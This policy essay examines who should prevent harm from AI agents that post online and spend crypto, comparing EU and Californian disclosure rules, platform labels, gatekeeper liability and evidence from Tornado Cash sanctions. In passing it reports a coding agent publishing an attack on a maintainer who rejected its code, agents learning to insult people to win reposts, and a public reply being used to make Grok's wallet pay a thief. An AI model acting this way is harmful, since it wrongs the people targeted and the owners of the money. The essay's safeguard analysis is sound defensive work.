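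Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Article 50 makes exceptions for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, and for cases where the AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act exempts much open-source software from its other rules, but not from Article 50.

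A reply or private message from Dana's agent is plainly a direct interaction, but a post addressed to nobody may not be. Another part of Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, with an exception for routine editing help. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty, but it did not propose delaying the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

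Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This rule might well cover an unsupervised agent that posts market news.

| Duty | Launchpad | Operator | Social platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: don't hide a bot to make a sale or win a vote | Only for bots it uses itself | Yes | No |
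| EU: tell people they are dealing with AI | Yes, if it is the provider | Only if the operator is also the provider | Only for its own AI, such as Grok |
| EU: mark generated content | Yes, if it provides the generating system, a duty it may share with the model developer | Normally no | Only for its own AI |
| EU: disclose deepfakes and some public-interest text | Only if it publishes them itself | Yes, if acting professionally | Only if it publishes them itself |
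| X's "Automated" label | Must not help users avoid it | Yes | Enforces it |

The EU's approach suits beginners better, because Virtuals can switch on a disclosure for every agent it hosts, even though Dana may never have heard of Article 50. California puts the duty on the person least likely to know about it, though its law poses little risk to someone who doesn't intend to deceive anyone. X's *Privacy Center* is closer to California's approach. Since 9 October 2026, its terms have made users responsible for features that "perform autonomous actions on your behalf".

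### How well labels and detection work

X's 42,000 removals don't show how good its detection is, because nobody knows how many bots it missed. In 2024, Radivojevic and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame used a language model and browser automation to publish a harmless test post on all eight social platforms they tried. X was among the easiest to post on. Meta's services suspended their accounts three times before a fourth attempt worked. The experiment came before X's 2026 crackdown, and one harmless post is much harder to catch than a thousand adverts.

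Detection software has difficulty identifying text from language models. In 2023 Yang and Menczer, of Indiana University, found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT, many promoting crypto websites. They found it because some accounts had accidentally posted phrases such as "as an AI language model". The detectors they tried couldn't reliably distinguish these accounts from human ones.

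Stricter detector settings would catch more bots but also flag more people. In 2023, Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on essays by non-native English speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61% as AI-written. A platform that suspended accounts on this basis would silence many people for writing plain English. The detectors in both studies are now old, but language models have also improved since then.

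Readers also struggle to spot bots. In another Notre Dame experiment, people who knew that some accounts in a discussion were bots correctly told bots from humans only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

People buy less when they know the seller is a bot. In a 2019 study, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a person. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold about as well as skilled staff, but disclosing the chatbot at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. The effect may be smaller now that people are more used to AI, but an operator who sells through an agent still has a strong reason to leave the label off. Labels could even help operators who don't use them, if readers come to assume that an unlabeled account belongs to a human.

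A label also doesn't restrict what the agent writes. Yao discusses a coding agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting program matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Everyone involved knew that the author was an AI agent, but Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments took its side.

### When an agent can both post and pay

An agent that can post and hold tokens can profit by promoting the tokens it owns. In the earlier bonding-curve example, Dana doubled an investment of 2,000 VIRTUAL because two strangers bought afterward. A single popular post could attract that many buyers. By comparison, jobs on Virtuals have paid agents less than $2 on average.

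An agent may adopt harmful posting tactics without being told to. Marino and Juels mention that an agent told to maximise reposts on X might learn that insulting people works best. They expect agents to find similar shortcuts in crypto because money helps with so many goals. For example, an agent told to grow its wallet might discover that it earns more by posting enthusiastically than by designing logos.

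Readers wouldn't learn about the holding from X's label or an Article 50 disclosure. US advertising rules generally require people who endorse a product to disclose a financial interest that readers wouldn't expect, and Dana can't avoid this requirement by having software write the endorsement. A launchpad could make compliance easy by listing the agent's wallet address and largest holdings on the agent's profile. Anyone could then check the holdings on the blockchain.

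A public reply can also become a payment order, as in the theft from Grok's wallet. X allows a tip service to send crypto only when a user asks for it, but this rule mainly protects against unwanted contact and doesn't establish that the person asking owns the money. A safer service would treat a post as a request and have the owner confirm the payment somewhere strangers can't write.

The social media account is another weak point. If a wallet belongs to whoever controls an X account, as Bankr said of Grok's wallet, someone who steals the account's password may get the money too. X's authenticity policy lists sharing passwords or cookies with a malicious app among the ways people lose accounts. Browser automation increases this risk more than a delegated login does, because the agent's machine holds credentials that give full access to the account.

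A thief who takes over a social media account can profit without access to the agent's wallet. In October 2024 someone took over the X account of Andy Ayrey, Truth Terminal's creator, and used it to promote a new token. Crypto analysts estimated that the thief made about $600,000 by selling the token to Ayrey's followers. Even if X returns a stolen account to its owner, it can't refund the followers.

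An owner who can manage a wallet only by posting on X could lose access to the money if X suspends the account. ElizaOS waited about six months to get its suspended account back. Any service that links a wallet to a social media account should give the owner another way to reach the money and pause the agent.

### Anonymous and satirical agents

Disclosure rules can also do harm. A person who runs an agent that collects evidence of police corruption may have good reasons to stay anonymous. US law strongly protects anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

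Someone who uses an agent to publish evidence anonymously faces much less risk if the agent must disclose that it is a bot than if it must disclose the operator's name. Readers can weigh the evidence knowing that software compiled it, and the police still can't tell who the operator is. X's rules allow this because the linked human account can use a pseudonym. The greater danger is mistaken enforcement against humans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed an early version of California's bot law that would have required platforms to act on reports of unlabelled bots. It feared that people would report human opponents, who would then have to prove that they were human. The final law did not include this requirement.

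Labels harm satire more than other posts. X requires a parody account's name to begin with "Parody", which makes an agent that imitates a pompous politician less funny. But the agent can also answer thousands of people in the politician's voice, and some who see only one reply could mistake it for the politician's. For deepfakes in obviously satirical works, the EU requires only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. X could achieve much the same by putting a label on the profile and beside each reply instead of in the name.

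The case for operator anonymity is much weaker once an agent asks for money. Someone buying a token from a satirical agent needs to know whether the operator holds most of the supply. It seems fair to let operators stay anonymous to the public if their agents are labeled as bots and only speak, but to require operators whose agents sell or promote something to disclose who stands to profit.

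## Which company is best placed to prevent harm

Virtuals can close an account, X can suspend one, and Circle can freeze a USDC balance. A legislator who wants fewer agents to lose money or run scams can therefore choose among several companies. Lawyers and economists have two well-known tests for this kind of choice, one designed for misconduct and the other for accidents, both of which agents cause.

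### Kraakman's conditions for gatekeepers

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered when the law should penalise someone for failing to prevent another person's wrongdoing. The standard cases were lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper, in this sense, supplies something the wrongdoer needs and can withhold it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied the idea to internet companies and quotes Kraakman's four conditions, which amount to the following:

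1. Practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter serious misconduct.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever else the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, such as honest clients whom a nervous accountant turns away.

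Launchpads meet some of these conditions better than others. Direct penalties do little against an operator who uses a pseudonym or has no money. Launchpads do have some reason to prevent harm. Bankr, for example, promised to reimburse the users of 14 breached wallets, presumably to keep its customers. But a launchpad that earns a fee on every token trade also earns money from scams. Some harms are easier to detect than others. Software can check whether a payment exceeds $200, but a person may need an hour to decide whether an agent's post about a token is a lie.

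Reliable prevention is the hardest condition to meet, because a determined fraudster can leave the launchpad and run ElizaOS on a laptop.

Kraakman distinguished three roles, which suit different companies here. A "bouncer" refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test, as a stablecoin issuer does when it blocks a listed address. A "chaperone" watches and influences a client over a long relationship, which is closer to what a launchpad could do. A "whistleblower" reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, which any of these companies could do.

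All of this assumes that somebody is misbehaving. Lobstar Wilde's operator did nothing dishonest, and neither would Dana if Dana's agent overpaid for an illustration, so neither case involves a plan that penalties could deter.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The other test, from Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), is that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, called the cheapest cost avoider. Wagman suggests using this test to settle in advance who is responsible for agents' purchases.

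The figures in this example are invented. Suppose operators run 10,000 agents, and 1% of the agents lose $2,000 each in a year, for a total of $200,000. A launchpad could prevent 60% of the losses by checking each agent's settings and payments, at a cost of $5 per agent. Training the users instead would cost $20 per user and prevent 30%.

| | No precaution | Launchpad check | User training |
|---|---|---|---|
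| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Losses prevented | $0 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Losses that remain | $200,000 | $80,000 | $140,000 |
| Total cost | $200,000 | $130,000 | $340,000 |

The launchpad is the cheapest cost avoider, and training users is worse than doing nothing. If the law puts the losses on the launchpad, the launchpad will spend $5 per agent on the check to save $12, and no regulator has to order the check or know these numbers. If the losses stay with users, they will sensibly refuse a $20 course that saves each of them $6 on average, and the $200,000 loss will continue.

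Cheaper training can't reverse the result by itself, because even free training would leave $140,000 in losses, which is more than the total cost with the launchpad's check. Doing nothing becomes the cheapest option if the check costs more than $12 per agent, if it prevents less than 25% of losses, or if fewer than about 0.42% of agents lose money.

The assumption I would trust least is one that the table leaves out, which is that all 10,000 operators stay.

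Suppose some operators dislike the check and move to software without one, where agents lose money twice as often. The check saves a net $7 for each operator who stays, but adds $20 in expected losses for each one who leaves. If more than about 26% leave, it does more harm than good. Earlier rules for intermediaries provide some evidence of how many would leave.

MacCarthy (2010), in *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters*, argues that the cheapest-cost principle should not decide liability by itself, and that legislators should also ask whether the market has failed to provide the precaution, whether its benefits exceed its costs, and whether the result is fair. MacCarthy used to be a senior vice president at Visa, which had an interest in avoiding liability, but the questions are good ones. In the example, users should be glad to pay $5 for a check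 worth $12, so a launchpad could sell it without a rule. The case for a rule therefore depends on beginners not knowing the odds. Fairness matters when the operator is a fraudster, who ought to pay first even if the launchpad could have stopped the fraud for less.

### What each company can stop and reverse

| Control point | What it sees | What it can stop | What it can reverse | How people get around it |
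|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchpad | The agent's settings and the requests that pass through its servers | A tool request, a payment or the whole agent | Its own fees and little else | Another launchpad, or a framework on a laptop |
| Model developer | The text, often without the operator's name | A harmful request, or a launchpad's access to the model | Nothing | A model that runs on the operator's own machine |
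| Wallet provider | Each transaction it signs | Any payment that needs its signature | Nothing after settlement | A key that the operator generates |
| Stablecoin issuer | Every transfer of its token, by address | Further movement of frozen tokens | Sometimes a theft, if the thief still holds the tokens | A quick swap into another token |
| Exchange | Customers' identities, deposits and withdrawals | A trade or a withdrawal | Transfers of money still in its accounts | An exchange abroad, or one that runs on smart contracts |
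| Social platform | Posts and how accounts behave | Posts and accounts | A post, but not the purchases it prompted | New accounts or browser automation |
| Operator | The goal and the results | The agent, if the operator is watching | Whatever a recipient agrees to return | No need, if the operator is the one causing harm |

The launchpad and the wallet provider are best placed to stop a bad payment because they can act before it settles. The launchpad is better able to spot the problem, since it may know both that the user asked for logos and that the agent is about to buy a meme token. The wallet provider has more control over the payment, because the agent can't spend without a signature. Stablecoin issuers and exchanges matter mostly after the payment, when they may still be able to freeze some of the funds.

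Every company in the table has a weak point. Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy* that anyone who generates a key pair can transact on a blockchain without approval from a government or institution. Xu considers this a benefit because it would let agents take part in the economy independently, but it also means that a wallet provider can block only people who choose to use it. Marino and Juels list other ways around crypto controls, including exchanges that barely check customers, stablecoins with laxer rules, and mixers. They add that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them.

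Dividing the work among so many companies creates gaps between them. The Grok theft happened in one such gap, between xAI and Bankr. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on US securities law, compares several gatekeepers on one deal to people who jointly cause an injury, and suggests reforms that would compel the gatekeepers to cooperate.

### The case for regulating launchpads

Launchpads choose the default settings, and beginners mostly keep them. When Virtuals restricts a new wallet to its own contracts, it protects thousands of operators who have never heard of the restriction. Bankr's users lost a safeguard, also without knowing about it, when a rewrite dropped it. One competent engineer at a launchpad can therefore prevent more losses than extensive advice to customers.

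Customers also use these platforms to avoid making technical decisions. By contrast, an experienced developer who assembles an agent from parts has made those decisions and can reasonably be held responsible for them.

Fees give launchpads money for precautions but also weaken their incentive to take them. ICLE, a think tank that applies economics to law, makes a similar argument about online platforms generally. It favours a duty of care because the law often holds intermediaries accountable when they can prevent harm caused by others at the lowest cost.

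Two cases show how such a duty can go wrong by penalizing a company that tries to prevent harm. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability for a defamatory newsletter because a US court thought it was a passive distributor. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, with more responsibility for what users posted, because Prodigy had tried to screen out objectionable messages. Zittrain points out that the CompuServe court was wrong about the facts, since CompuServe could have screened too. Congress soon overrode the Prodigy decision with Section 230.

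A rule for launchpads should base their duty to prevent harm on what they can control, whether or not they have chosen to use that control.

### The case against

People can run agents without a launchpad, and a strict rule might lead more of them to learn how. File sharing is a precedent. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain observes that the decision had no practical effect on the spread of file-sharing software, because newer versions didn't need a central company that a court could shut down. He expected regulators to next ask software authors to write programs that could be recalled or altered after installation. For ElizaOS, this would mean putting a remote off switch in open-source code. A fraudster could delete the switch, and honest users who kept it would be at risk if a thief gained control of it.

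Companies can also move. Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reports that average monthly inflows to Garantex, a Russia-based crypto exchange, more than doubled after the United States sanctioned it in 2022. The sanctions came shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the war may explain much of the growth. Still, the sanctions didn't cut Garantex off from its customers, and a launchpad needs even less physical presence than an exchange.

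Overblocking is a less visible problem. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), by the digital rights group CDT, warns that the threat of liability makes intermediaries less willing to host what users want to publish. A launchpad that has to pay for the scams it misses usually pays nothing when it blocks an honest agent. In the worked example, the check saves $70,000 overall. Wrongly freezing 500 honest agents, at a cost to the operator of $140 each, would cancel that saving, but none of the cost would appear in the launchpad's accounts.

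Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. If a compliance team costs $500,000 a year, a launchpad with a million agents pays 50 cents per agent, while one with 10,000 agents pays $50. A few firms already hold much of the market's value, and this difference in costs could discourage the competitors most likely to offer better terms.

These objections are much weaker against a default spending cap than against a duty to prevent all fraud, which would justify most of them. A cap costs little to build, and an operator who dislikes it can raise it instead of moving abroad.

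### What happened after the Tornado Cash sanctions

The US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022 and lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The case was a hard test of regulating through intermediaries because nobody could switch off the smart contracts.

Use of the mixer collapsed anyway. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, counted deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains and found that activity fell by more than 90% within a month on each. Other estimates differ because they cover different periods and measures:

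- Chainalysis, a company that traces crypto, found that inflows fell 68% in the first 30 days, as Blockworks reports.
- Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a New York Fed study, put the drop in transaction volume on Ethereum at about 72%.
- Wu and Bear (2026), in *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, found a 97% fall in daily transactions on the main version.

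Most of the restrictions on using Tornado Cash came from companies around its contracts. Infrastructure providers blocked access to the service. Ethermine, which had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other Ethereum miner, stopped processing them, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). People could still reach the contracts by typing commands instead of using the website, and in under two months 487 addresses deposited about $62.6 million that way or by similar means. That averages almost $129,000 per address, although a few very large deposits could account for most of the total.

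Lawful users were disproportionately likely to leave Tornado Cash after the sanctions. The share of depositors who had received their funds from centralised exchanges, which generally have compliance programmes, fell from about 14% before the sanctions to under 3% afterwards. Wu and Bear cite one estimate that roughly 70% of the volume before the sanctions was lawful. They also cite a study that found attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum-related security incidents up to mid-2025.

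CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Trading Volumes Nosedived 90% After U.S. Sanctions* (2023) reports that North Korean hackers had mostly switched from Tornado Cash to other mixers. By 2025, according to Wu and Bear, the most sophisticated groups had largely replaced mixers with services that move tokens between blockchains. This is hard to reconcile with the 78% figure unless less sophisticated attackers kept using mixers.

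Tornado Cash seems to have lost most of its users but kept much of its money, although researchers also disagree about how much money it lost. Cristodaro and colleagues describe a run in which the Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the one for the largest deposits grew beyond its earlier size. That pool held most of the funds, so both findings could be true for a while. But Cristodaro and colleagues' own counts of deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 ETH was still there in June 2025, compared with a little over 200,000 before the sanctions.

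This evidence suggests that launchpads are better placed to prevent accidents than crime. Dana resembles the depositor who came from an exchange and left when the service became risky and inconvenient. Few people like Dana would install a framework to escape a spending cap, so beginners seem unlikely to leave at the 26% rate that would ruin the launchpad's check. A fraudster resembles the depositors who stayed or found another route. The comparison is rough because breaking sanctions can be a crime and changing a default setting is not. A milder rule should also drive away fewer people of either kind.

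A rule works better if honest people have a compliant service to move to. Average daily transactions across all privacy services on Ethereum later fell by 48%, which suggests that many of the lawful users stopped using such tools. Among the services that remained, Railgun's share rose from 13% in 2022 to 71% in 2025. Railgun checks deposits against lists of suspicious addresses and lets users prove that their money passed.

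However, a launchpad that loses its honest customers because of a badly designed rule may not get them back when the government repeals it. Cristodaro and colleagues saw no real recovery on Tornado Cash after the sanctions ended, although their data stop only three months later.

### What happened after the chip liability shift

US card networks took a different approach to counterfeit cards. They announced in 2011 and 2012 that from October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal would bear the loss when someone paid there with a counterfeit copy of a chip card. Until then, the bank that issued the card had generally borne the loss. The networks could easily collect from shops through chargebacks, in which the bank takes the payment back from the shop. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) describes this process.

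Shops bought the terminals without anyone having to inspect or fine them. Chip payments rose from less than 5% of in-person credit and ordinary debit transactions in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to the Kansas City Fed.

Fraud is a less happy story. The figures below are for ordinary debit cards, in cents lost to counterfeiting per $100 spent in person.

| Network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
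| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Networks that traditionally ask for a PIN | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

American cards kept their magnetic stripes, so thieves could copy the stripe onto a fake card, damage the fake card's chip and get the terminal to read the stripe instead. Many American cards also worked without a PIN. Fraud with lost or stolen cards on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks almost tripled between 2015 and 2021. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016), Mastercard reported early on that counterfeit costs fell 54% at retailers that had switched or nearly switched to chips. But that figure left out retailers without chip terminals, where counterfeiters had reason to go.

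In Britain, counterfeit fraud at tills fell 56% after chip cards arrived, while online fraud rose 64%, according to figures quoted at a U.S. congressional hearing. The United States didn't see the same immediate jump. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that online and other remote fraud on the largest debit networks had already risen from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, and rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because in-person fraud was still fairly easy, and that American companies had better online defences than companies in other countries had at the same stage.

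The shift moved losses to shops. By 2021, shops on the largest networks were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person debit fraud, compared with 4.3 cents for card issuers. Cardholders' losses also rose, to 2.5 cents, even though the rules protecting them hadn't changed, and the Kansas City Fed doesn't know why.

A similar rule would probably get launchpads to install whatever safeguard it specified. If launchpads had to repay thefts that an enforced list of approved recipients would have stopped, most would have such a list within a year. But the safeguard has to cover every way of moving money. Otherwise thieves could exploit a gap such as the signed messages that escape Virtuals' restriction on new wallets, much as they exploited the magnetic stripe on payment cards.

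Without chargebacks, a launchpad's crypto customers would also need another way to collect, such as a court order, an insurance policy or money the launchpad had set aside.

### Five measures

Safe defaults would have the widest effect for the least money. A new agent could start with a total limit of $200, a list of permitted recipients and a pause button, all enforced by a system the agent can't change. The operator could raise the limit after confirming how much the agent could lose. Even an operator who clicked straight through the confirmation would have to choose to raise the limit before putting their savings at risk.

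**Delays** address the most damaging transfers. A launchpad might hold a payment to a new recipient for 24 hours if it exceeds $1,000 or a fifth of the wallet's balance. Each of the transfers from Grok and Lobstar Wilde would have triggered this delay, and enough people were watching both wallets that somebody would very likely have objected in time. Trades whose proceeds return to the same wallet could be exempt, since a trader can't wait a day. Thieves would then try to steal through bad trades, so the exemption would need a limit on the size of trades in obscure tokens.

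**Incident reporting** would address the lack of data. Regulators don't know whether 1% or 0.1% of agents lose money each year, and the worked example gives opposite answers for those two rates. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) assesses a proposal, inspired by anti-money-laundering rules, for gatekeepers to report to regulators. A launchpad could report any loss above $10,000 or any fault affecting more than 100 users within 72 hours, with the cause and the settings in force. The reports should go to a body that shares the lessons without naming companies that reported promptly, because otherwise companies will overlook incidents to avoid reporting them.

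**Insurance or a bond** would provide money for victims. Wagman argues that once the law assigns a risk clearly, companies can price and insure it. In the example, expected losses are $20 per agent without the launchpad's check and $8 with it, so an insurer could cut the premium by up to $12 if the launchpad runs the check, which costs $5. But agents on one launchpad can all fail together. A flaw that emptied 5,000 wallets of $2,000 each would cost $10 million, or fifty years of ordinary losses in the example, so insurers would cap their cover or charge a lot for it.

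A bond is money that the launchpad deposits and forfeits if it doesn't pay valid claims. It can cover claims even if the company is abroad or goes bankrupt, but only up to the amount deposited, and a small launchpad may be unable to raise enough money. Xia and colleagues see bonds as acceptable for lower-risk agents that assist people, but favor stronger technical guarantees where the stakes are high.

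**A safe harbour** would limit the liability of a launchpad that met a recognised standard. Clear law seems to change how intermediaries behave. Brownworth and colleagues found that some large block builders, the firms that assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks, began excluding transactions involving the mixer Tornado Cash when a US court upheld sanctions against it in August 2023. These builders had hesitated for a year while the law was in doubt.

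A safe harbour for companies that meet a standard would require that standard to exist first. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents were final. If Congress created a safe harbour now, the largest launchpads would probably write the standard themselves, and it might describe whatever they already do.

### Three ways to combine them

| Package | What a launchpad would have to do | Who bears the remaining losses | Main danger |
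|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Safe defaults and incident reports | Mostly users | Victims of a launchpad's own mistakes may get nothing |
| Funded | The same, plus delays on large transfers and insurance or a bond | The launchpad for its own faults, up to the insured amount, and users for their own choices | Small launchpads may close or move abroad |
| Safe harbour | Meet an approved standard in return for limited liability | Users, above the limit | A weak standard protects the launchpad better than it protects users |

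The basic package seems worth requiring of every launchpad now. It costs little, it doesn't depend on a mature standard, and people who dislike the defaults can change them, so they have little reason to leave. Evidence from Tornado Cash suggests it would do little about organised fraud. Tackling that requires exchanges and stablecoin issuers to act on stolen money, and authorities to prosecute operators.

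The funded package makes sense for launchpads that handle large sums, perhaps those whose agents can together move more than $1 million a month. Below that level, a bond might cost more than the losses it covers. The duty should fall on whichever company can make a wallet pay, whatever it calls itself. For ChatGPT Wallet, that is largely OpenAI. Volunteers who maintain a framework would have no such duty because they can't make anyone's wallet pay. A wallet provider that only signs the transactions a launchpad requests should have to enforce the limits and delays, but not judge the purchases.

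A safe harbour can wait until the incident reports show which safeguards reduce losses. It should then exclude any company that, like Bankr, has removed a safeguard it knew it needed.
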